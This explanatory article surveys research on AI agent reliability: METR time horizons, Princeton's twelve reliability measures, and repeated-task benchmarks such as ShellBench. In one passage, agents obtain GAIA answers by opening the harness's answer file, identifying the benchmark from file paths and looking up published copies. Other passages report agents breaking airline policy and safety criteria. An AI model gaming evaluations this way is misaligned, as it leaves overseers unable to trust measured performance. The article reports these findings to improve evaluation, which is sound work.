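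Experiments that lengthen a single task can separate them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the half-life model in another form. If a model gets each step right with probability q and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln q

The 50 percent horizon is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. This gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the achievable task ten times longer, even though it looks like stagnation on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short benchmarks give a false impression of slowing progress. On these assumptions, capability also depends on reliability, because the horizon can double only if the error rate per step halves.

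They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

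To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models did better with a long but correct history, but even models with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when the history contained errors. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of mistakes with another.

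Reasoning removed this effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Training that rewards success may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern of errors, or each turn may have had less influence on the next because the software deleted earlier reasoning from the conversation. Instructing models to recheck their totals did not fully solve the problem, but showing them only the most recent turns helped.

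Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80 percent success, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's accuracy per step was constant, it made about one error in 9,750 steps, and its horizon at 99 percent success would be only 98 steps.

Adding numbers differs greatly from agent work, where many actions are possible and the agent can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because deciding which step of a messy task was wrong is partly subjective.

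*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) is a larger test of how success falls with the number of steps, covering nine models and 10,664 runs. Its results support a roughly constant risk of failure at each step. A geometric curve, on which the agent loses the same fraction of its success rate with every step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, the only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden threshold, so a slowly rising or falling risk could have passed as constant. In the other eight combinations, strong models were almost perfect up to some number of steps and then failed abruptly. Extrapolating to high success rates can mislead in such cases, because tests with fewer steps would not reveal the drop.

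### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

Since tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" can mean that an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on an hour-long task of average difficulty, or on one drawn at random. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, calls the first typical success and the second marginal success.

When success rates are high, marginal success (the average across tasks of a given length) is lower than success on a typical task of that length, because harder tasks lower the average more than easier ones raise it. Take an agent with an 80 percent chance on a typical task, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that half of the tasks of that length are harder, with odds of success eight times lower, and half are easier, with odds eight times higher. The agent succeeds on 33 percent of the hard tasks and 97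 percent of the easy ones, for an average of 65 percent. If its chance on a typical task is 99 percent, its average is 96 percent, so it fails almost four times as often on average as on a typical task.

Moss estimated the spread from METR's data with an item response model, which exam boards use to score candidates and questions on one scale. At 50 percent success, the two definitions give the same horizon. At 80 percent, they differ by about a factor of ten, and the best models' marginal horizon is roughly six minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons, which he took to be typical ones, were about ten times too long.

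Replies from METR persuaded Moss to withdraw part of this. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, including the hard ones, so its horizons are closer to marginal than to typical. A statistician who works with METR had built a Bayesian model that used the marginal definition, and its 80 percent horizons for the best models were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss included tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated. An error in a task's length looks like a difference in difficulty, which exaggerates the spread of difficulty.

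The tenfold gap therefore doesn't show that METR overstates reliability tenfold. It also doesn't show whether reliability improves as fast as capability, because Moss's model gives each AI model one ability score, and a higher score lengthens typical and marginal horizons by the same factor. Being able to tell the hard tasks from the easy ones beforehand is what matters in practice.

GPT-5's 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies a 99 percent horizon of two minutes on the half-life model and about half a minute on the logistic curve. But METR found that it succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks around two hours long. An employer who could recognise those tasks could give them to GPT-5 and expect few failures. It is unclear how few, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task would still succeed in all six runs more than half the time.

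Two analyses that Zhao cites find that runs of the same task tend to end the same way throughout METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Merlet Echavarría estimated that the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon. The two lengths would be equal if agents failed the same tasks every time, and the first would be four times shorter if every task had the same half-life.

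### Comparing agents with people

People fail long tasks too, so a fixed threshold of 99 percent may be stricter than the standard for human work. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as the people METR tested. If β is the agent's slope, β_H is the slope for people, and a and a_H are the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, the two logistic curves cross at the length t where

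log₂ t = (a − a_H) / (β − β_H)

METR's testers had a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes, which GPT-5 had already passed. Their success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer, and the two curves cross at about four and a half hours. Up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months. By this measure, agents were gaining on people much faster than METR's chart suggests.

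METR then tested Claude Opus 4.5, whose slope of 0.40 was almost the same as the human slope of 0.38. The denominator was therefore close to zero, and the crossing point jumped from 440 minutes to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this number literally. METR also considers its human results a weak standard, because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could complete 50 percent of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22 percent on their fitted curve, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes, below the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

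Another weakness of the measure as a guide to reliability is that a flatter curve raises it while lowering the 80 and 99 percent horizons. A flatter curve means better results on very long tasks but worse results on short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a flatter curve than earlier models, which is why its crossing point moved so far, to hundreds of billions of minutes, and why its 50 percent horizon was more than ten times as long as its 80 percent horizon.

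The human curve also helps check the extrapolation. Extended to 99 percent success, it gives skilled professionals a horizon of between one and two seconds, which is implausibly short. Either the testers failed through carelessness or bad luck that had little to do with task length, or the logistic curve is inaccurate this far from its middle. If the curve is inaccurate there, the agents' 99 percent horizons are just as doubtful.

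### Whether the 99 percent horizon grows at the same rate

METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them. The estimate would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring rule, even a perfect agent will score only 99 percent. METR still expects a similar trend at higher success levels, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent are similar to each other.

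The 99 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons only if the whole curve of success rate against task length shifts towards longer tasks without changing shape. Such a shift would produce equal growth at 50 and 80 percent, but those two horizons could also grow equally while the 99 percent horizon stays the same.

If an agent fails one run in 200 for reasons unrelated to the task's length, such as misreading an instruction, its success rate cannot exceed 99.5 percent. With a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon a fifth as long, its 99 percent horizon is about a minute and a half, compared with three and a half minutes without the cap. It has no 99.9 percent horizon, and would still have none if its 50 and 80 percent horizons doubled ten times. METR fitted a curve with the same cap to Claude Opus 4.6 and, after adjusting for noise, got 50 and 80 percent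 horizons within about 12 percent of those without the cap. Those two horizons therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a cap exists.

METR's results for individual models also can't confirm that the 99 percent horizon grows at the same rate as the 50 percent horizon. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a flatter curve, so the logistic formula implies that the 99 percent horizon fell from about half a minute to about seven seconds. A real fall of that size is unlikely. METR predicts new results better when it gives all models the same slope, and the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The data are therefore too uncertain to show whether the 99 percent horizon rose or fell between the two models.

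A handful of tasks can also distort an individual model's curve. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that METR's first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' 50 percent horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours but on none of the six between two and four hours. Those six failures pulled the curve below the model's actual success rates on shorter tasks. A METR researcher replied that the exponential trend still appears when other curves are fitted, even a deliberately crude straight line. That supports the growth trend for the 50 percent horizon, which lies in the middle of the data, but the choice of curve matters far more at 99 percent.

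METR's expectation is a reasonable guess for failures that accumulate over a long task, since an agent that makes fewer errors per step will get further at every success level. The expectation has little support for failures that can happen on a task of any length, and measuring those failures directly takes many runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time on a given kind of task, a tester needs about 300 runs with no failures. Showing the same for 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

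## Princeton's twelve measures of agent reliability

A time horizon shows how often an agent fails on tasks of a given length. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure how agents fail. They tested 15 models on the same two sets of tasks and scored them on twelve measures. In the lay summary of the paper's final version, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, they conclude that the models became far more capable over two years but only slightly more reliable.

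Some of Princeton's individual measures support the claim that reliability improves more slowly than capability, including the measure of whether an agent's confidence separates its failures from its successes. The results on rule-breaking are evidence against the claim, because violations fell faster than failures did. The overall reliability score is weaker evidence than the individual measures, because part of it can rise with accuracy alone and another part can fall as an agent gets better.

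### How the tests worked

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues give this span as 24 months. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Its scoring software compares the agent's answer with a single known answer. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change bookings and issue refunds for a simulated customer. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

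Every agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The group then disturbed the tasks in three ways. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Fault-injection software made some tool calls fail, mostly with timeouts and server errors. In a third set of runs, the group changed the format of data and tools, for instance by turning "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM" or renaming a field. After finishing a task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for broken rules and harmful errors.

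Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word selection wherever they could, so that any variation would come from other sources. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran on their makers' defaults. This could make newer agents look less consistent than older ones, since four of the seven models released after mid-2025 were reasoning models, compared with two of the eight released before.

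### What the measures count

All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Successes and failures across runs of one task |
| Consistency | Action types | How often each kind of action occurs in different runs |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and tool calls in different runs |
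| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with failing tools and the normal rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed formats and the normal rate |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success rate with paraphrased instructions and the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Average stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and confidence in failures |
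| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence in each attempt and its outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks without a broken rule and all tasks |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur |

The robustness measures are ratios. An agent's score for paraphrased instructions is

R = min(accuracy with paraphrases / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent that drops from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20 to 18 percent.

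To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group attempts by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random guessing scores 0.5. A refund agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and always states 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but staff cannot use its confidence to decide which refunds to check.

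The Brier score reflects both properties. If c is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone for predictability. Consistency is the average of the outcome score, the resource score and the mean of the two action scores, and robustness is the average of its three ratios. The overall reliability score is then

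reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Safety has its own formula:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average hides rare disasters, and they recommend treating it as a hard constraint instead. An agent that behaves safely on 99 percent of tasks and does the worst possible harm on the rest has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, those disasters would lower the total by 0.0025.

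### Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of one task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always fails, falls to 0 if it succeeds half the time, and returns to 1 if it always succeeds. The preprint used a different formula, which was wrong:

| Successes in five runs | Preprint formula | Corrected formula |
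|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The preprint divided the variance of an agent's outcomes on a task by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. But outcomes that are either 0 or 1 always have that variance. The preprint also used a small-sample estimate of variance, which is 5/4 as large when there are five runs. The ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results, and the software raised the resulting −0.25 to zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, credits four outside readers with spotting the mistake. The corrected formula divides the variance actually observed by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate.

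This gives a smooth scale, but it also ties the score to accuracy. Suppose the old version of a refund agent failed a task five times out of five, and the new version succeeds three times out of five. The new version is more useful, but its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. A later version that succeeds four times out of five still scores only 0.36.

The GAIA results show the same pattern. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an outcome consistency of 0.84 for both the least accurate agent, Claude 3 Haiku, which got 12.9 percent of questions right, and the most accurate, which got 79.2 percent right. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing the same questions.

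Outcome consistency is easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. With five runs per task, this chance is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency), or about 10 percent for both agents. If each agent's chance of success were the same on every question, two runs would differ 22 percent of the time for Claude 3 Haiku and 33 percent for the most accurate agent. The most accurate agent is therefore more consistent relative to its accuracy.

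GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is less steady than either. On GAIA, its accuracy was 62.8 percent and its outcome consistency was 0.60, so two runs of the same question gave one right and one wrong answer 25 percent of the time. That is more than half of the 47 percent expected if it were equally likely to get every question right. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 and a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA, and 0.84 and 0.89 on τ-bench. Another agent had a higher reliability score on GAIA, 0.82, with an accuracy of 25.7 percent.

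Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although the newest models were all noticeably more accurate. The newest models again improved slightly on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all 15 models. Averaged over the two benchmarks, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which means that two runs of the same task end differently 8 to 28 percent of the time. That consistency is low for an agent that handles refunds, but far above the 0.20 that an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every task would average over five runs.

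Agents also vary in how they work from one run to the next. All 15 scored higher for using the same types of action in each run than for taking them in the same order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues describe as "what but not when". Some gap is to be expected, because two runs can only follow the same sequence if they also use the same actions. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that the cost and effort of its runs on one question typically varied by about half of their average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

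Agents' consistency usually rose or fell steadily with the difficulty of GAIA's questions. The group had instead expected agents to be least consistent on medium-difficulty questions, where they succeed about half the time. Some models became more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they failed them every time.

Not every user wants consistency. An agent that suggests product names is of little use if it produces the same list on every run, and one that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose.

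### Better calibration, but little better discrimination

Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. On τ-bench, however, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, though modestly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. If an agent always stated 90 percent confidence, raising its accuracy from 16.7 to 80 percent would raise its calibration score from 0.27 to 0.90 without improving its self-assessment. The least accurate agent's calibration score averaged 0.36 over the two benchmarks, and the most accurate agent's averaged 0.80.

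Discrimination doesn't rise automatically in this way, and it improved much less. It generally improved on τ-bench, but it stagnated on GAIA and declined in some of the most recent models. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the least accurate agent scored 0.57 and the most accurate 0.54, barely better than guessing. The best score, 0.75, came from an agent with 74.6 percent accuracy, so an agent can have both high accuracy and useful confidence.

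On GAIA, the most accurate agent had a Brier score of 0.80. It would have scored slightly better, about 0.84, if it had stated 79 percent confidence on every question.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether an employer could use the ratings to decide which results to accept. They discarded the attempts in which an agent was least confident and checked whether the rest succeeded more often. On GAIA, this modestly raised the success rate of most agents. On τ-bench, it helped most agents no more than discarding attempts at random would have, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained modestly. An employer therefore can't rely on most of these agents to flag their own bad refunds. Even an accurate rating would come too late to stop a bad refund, because the agent gives it after finishing the task.

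A review of the preprint, posted on the open-review platform PREreview, objects that the wording of a question can change a model's rating of its own confidence. Other methods include reading the probabilities a model assigns to its words and training a separate system to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because companies that pay for access to leading models usually can't see those probabilities, and other methods cost more or need data on past failures. Their results therefore describe the ratings an ordinary customer gets, and the models may contain better information about their errors than those ratings show.

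### Tool faults and reworded requests

Most agents scored well when tools failed or formats changed, probably in part because the tests were mild. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, 20 percent of tool calls initially fail, but the software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 percent chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5 percent of the time, so the agent would see a fault in about 2 percent of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues also say their format changes cover only a small part of the changes that happen in real use, where a company might replace a whole database.

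Rewording the request hurt performance more, particularly on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 for paraphrased instructions, meaning it succeeded 23 percent less often when the same questions were written in the style of a hurried user. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a reworded request to an airline still leads to a small set of valid actions, whereas a slight misreading on GAIA can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

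Because the formula caps every ratio at 1, an agent loses points if it happens to do worse on paraphrases but gains none if it happens to do better. Random variation therefore lowers the scores, especially for agents with few successes to begin with.

### Fewer violations, with severe ones remaining

Agents improved most clearly at following the airline's rules. GPT-4o checked whether each agent changed a booking without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check or let a customer persuade it to ignore a policy. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model a compliance score of 0.359, so it broke at least one rule on about 64 percent of tasks. The results imply violations on about 7 percent of tasks for GPT-5.5 and about 2 percent for the most accurate agent. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

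The remaining violations weren't necessarily milder. Their average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and about 0.6 for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 had so few violations that its average is very uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues say most violations were low to moderate in severity and severe ones were rare. But their scale is skewed towards mild ratings. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. The formula counts that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and gives the full weight of 1 only to scores above 8.

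Nobody has shown how accurately GPT-4o judges harm, as PREreview points out, and Rabanser and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. The small number of runs limits the study more. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 attempts under normal conditions. If an agent caused no disaster in any of them, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, and higher if runs of the same task tend to end alike. The study can show that ordinary violations became less common, but it is far too small to measure rare, severe failures.

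### Accuracy and reliability on two different scales

The tracker averages each agent's results over GAIA and τ-bench. The table compares its least and most accurate agents:

| Score | Claude 3 Haiku | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and reliability by only 0.16. This comparison is unfair because reliability started at 0.69 and had little room to rise. Measuring the distance from a perfect score partly corrects for this. The failure rate (1 − accuracy) fell from 83.3 to 20 percent, a factor of 4.2, while the shortfall in reliability (1 − reliability) fell from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of 2.1. In other words, the failure rate halved about twice and the shortfall about once. Reliability still lags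 on this measure, but by much less than in the raw scores.

Such a comparison can show whether two scores rise together and whether one changes little while the other changes a lot, but it can't show that reliability improves half as fast as capability. A failure rate of 20 percent means that one attempt in five failed, whereas a shortfall of 0.15 is an average of squared errors, ratios and distances between sequences. Other reasonable formulas would change the factor of 2.1. For example, if Rabanser and colleagues had not squared 2p − 1, a task with four successes in five would score 0.6 instead of 0.36.

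The gain in the overall score is also hard to separate from accuracy. Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. If an agent always stated 90 percent confidence, its Brier score would rise from 0.32 to 0.83 as its accuracy rose from 16.7 to 80 percent, which is more than the rise in the table. In their post about the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues say they designed the metrics so that accuracy gains don't automatically raise reliability. The Brier score doesn't meet that aim for an overconfident agent. Consistency is distorted in the opposite direction, since Claude 3 Haiku scores high for repeatedly failing the same tasks.

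PREreview questions the equal weights and asks whether some measures are correlated, which would count the same property twice. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends heavily on predictability, because predictability scores span a range of 0.41 across the 15 agents, while consistency and robustness scores each span only 0.15. Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, which protects against selecting measures that would show slow progress.

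Measures that count events are easier to compare with a failure rate, and not all of them support the headline finding. From Claude 3 Haiku to the most accurate agent, the failure rate fell more than fourfold, but the chance that two runs of a task end differently fell only from about 13 to 9 percent. Rule violations fell faster than failures. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter as often as Claude 3 Haiku and broke rules about a ninth as often. The overall score doesn't reflect this improvement because it leaves out safety.

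Comparing two agents can't show a trend over time either. To look for one, Rabanser and colleagues plotted the reliability of all 15 agents by release date and found moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They think structured tasks may make steady behaviour easier, though the difference could also come from how hard the benchmarks are or how the group ran them. In their post, they noted that extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100 percent reliability in three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, because each further tenfold cut in the failure rate should be as hard as the last.

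The study used only two benchmarks, which are a small sample of what agents do. Other benchmarks that repeat tasks provide a wider check. The study also tested each model with only one harness per benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents whose retries and built-in checks could change the results.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

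While preparing the final version, the group found that agents could get GAIA's answers in three ways. The harness took each question from a file that also held the correct answer, and agents could open the folder containing that file. The paths to attached documents included the name GAIA, so agents could identify the benchmark they were taking. Many questions require web browsing, so agents could also look up published copies of the answers. The group found many cases in which an agent went straight to a known copy.

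The group removed the answers from the files and the benchmark's name from the paths, and blocked common websites that host GAIA. It also fixed faults that had held agents back, such as a missing software component that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

These problems affect reliability scores as well as accuracy. An agent that copies the right answer in every run looks accurate and consistent, and any confidence it reports is justified. An agent that can't open a spreadsheet looks inaccurate but perfectly consistent. The final results come after these repairs, but other copies of the answers may still be online.

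Errors in τ-bench had a similar effect. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so appears overconfident. Almost all agents had better predictability and safety on the 26 verified tasks than on the full set of 50, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Errors in the benchmark therefore caused some of the poor calibration measured on the full set.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

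A perfectly accurate agent is automatically consistent, but current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues therefore consider it practically vacuous to argue that developers should simply raise accuracy and let reliability follow. They say the same of a similar argument about fairness, that a classifier with no errors can't have a higher error rate for one group than for another.

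The Princeton team adds that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents are likely to stay well below 100 percent on current ones. Two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to an employer. If an agent fails on a fixed, recognisable set of tasks, its developers can look for the cause and its users can avoid giving it those tasks. Neither remedy works if it fails on different tasks each time. An agent can also do well on a benchmark's own wording but much worse when a customer phrases the request differently.

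The objection is stronger for some measures than others. High accuracy forces up outcome consistency. If a is an agent's average accuracy, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. High accuracy also forces up the Brier score of any confident agent, because an agent that is always certain of success has a Brier score equal to its accuracy.

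High accuracy doesn't force up the other measures in the same way. An agent with 99.9 percent accuracy could still be no more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, fail on paraphrases that the benchmark never included, and do serious harm in the one run in a thousand that goes wrong.

The reply about harder benchmarks also applies only where the work gets harder as agents improve. A shop that needs the same simple refunds every year could eventually have an agent accurate enough that inconsistency causes few problems. If the shop gives each better agent more complicated cases, its agents will keep succeeding on some runs and failing on others, which is the range where outcome consistency is lowest.

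## Benchmarks that repeat the same everyday task

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks. Other benchmarks have since adopted it, including APEX-Agents, which reports pass^8 on banking, consulting and legal work. Three benchmarks from 2026 repeat simpler requests that people might make of an assistant. In all three, the best models complete many more tasks at least once than they complete every time. But most of their failures occur on particular tasks, so they are far more consistent than they would be if failures were spread randomly across tasks. These benchmarks provide much less evidence on whether consistency improves from one generation of models to the next.

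### ShellBench and the independence calculation

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks for *ShellBench* from requests to personal AI assistants. They sorted more than 10 million requests, from users who had agreed to share them, into groups by similarity, and had developers turn common kinds into tests. In one task, the agent has to use 180 files to pick a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. An old web page in the files lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is closed that night for a private party.

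The group ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model couldn't run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 attempts. On 90 of the tasks, a language model grades the result against 5 to 13 yes-or-no criteria, and the attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. Code tests grade the other 10 tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding on 62.5 percent of attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1 percent of the time, and in all three 48.8 percent. Koc and colleagues calculated these last two scores from 1,500 groups of three attempts, one group for each combination of task, harness and effort level.

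Suppose instead that all the tasks were equally hard for GPT-6 Astra and that its attempts were independent. Its pass@3 would then be 1 − 0.375³, or 94.7 percent, and its pass^3 would be 0.625³, or 24.4 percent. The groups of three would have divided very differently:

| Result of three attempts | Observed | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| Mixed | 26.3% | 70.3% |
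| Three failures | 24.9% | 5.3% |

The attempts were separate runs, so one failure could not cause the next. The likely explanation is that GPT-6 Astra's chance of success varies a great deal from task to task. The model resembles the fixed-fault refund agent more than the random-fault one, but it had some mixed results, which a pure fixed-fault agent would not have had.

The result of one attempt is therefore a good predictor of the next. The three scores imply that GPT-6 Astra's next attempt at the same task succeeded 86 percent of the time after a success, but only 23 percent of the time after a failure. An employer can learn a good deal by trying an agent on each kind of task before relying on it, but a short trial is not enough to show that a task is safe to hand over, because even after two successes in a row, the third attempt failed about 9 percent of the time.

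Some failures that recur on every attempt come from habits that have little to do with ability. On the restaurant task, the models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but succeeded in only 152. The user had asked for a note naming all the files behind the decision, and another 331 attempts failed only because the note did not name them all. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and in one of nine in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. The fault therefore depended on the combination of model and harness, and changing the harness might fix it.

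Koc and colleagues also rescored the results without the criteria for naming sources and spotting outdated information. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 62.5 to 74.7 percent, so about a third of its failures disappeared. Whether those were real failures depends on the user. Someone looking for a restaurant would probably not mind a missing file name, but an accountant checking a payment would.

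### Stronger models repeat their successes more often

The ShellBench results also allow a comparison between weaker and stronger models on the same tasks. The last column here gives the chance that both of the other attempts succeed when one has succeeded, which is pass^3 divided by the success rate on one attempt:

| Model | One attempt | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard | Two more successes after one |
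|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 23.7% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 10.6% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 10.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% | 5.4% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 45% |

A success by a stronger model is much better evidence that it will succeed again than a success by a weaker one. This is partly because stronger models have higher average success rates, which also makes them more likely to succeed three times in a row. But models with nearly equal averages can still differ in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded slightly less often than Meta's Muse Wonder Full on single attempts, but more often succeeded on all three attempts.

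Harnesses also differ more in consistency than in average success on one attempt. Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness has little effect on performance, because average success on one attempt ranged only from 42.9 percent in Claude Code to 45.2 percent in OpenClaw. But for the 11 models that ran in every harness, pass^3, which measures consistency, averaged 24.5 percent in Claude Code, 28.5 percent in OpenClaw and 30 to 31 percent in the other three. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers help maintain, came first on single attempts by a hundredth of a percentage point but fourth on pass^3.

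Claude Code's low pass^3 may come partly from an intermittent fault. Muse Wonder Full left no files in 19 percent of its Claude Code runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon left none in 13 percent, though both almost always left files in most other harnesses. A fault like this lowers pass^3 more than it lowers the average, because a group of three runs fails if any one of them does.

### Safety criteria

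On ShellBench, 15.7 percent of all attempts broke at least one safety criterion, for example by revealing a private detail in a reply or recommending that the user pay the same bill twice. The rate was 9.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 24.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

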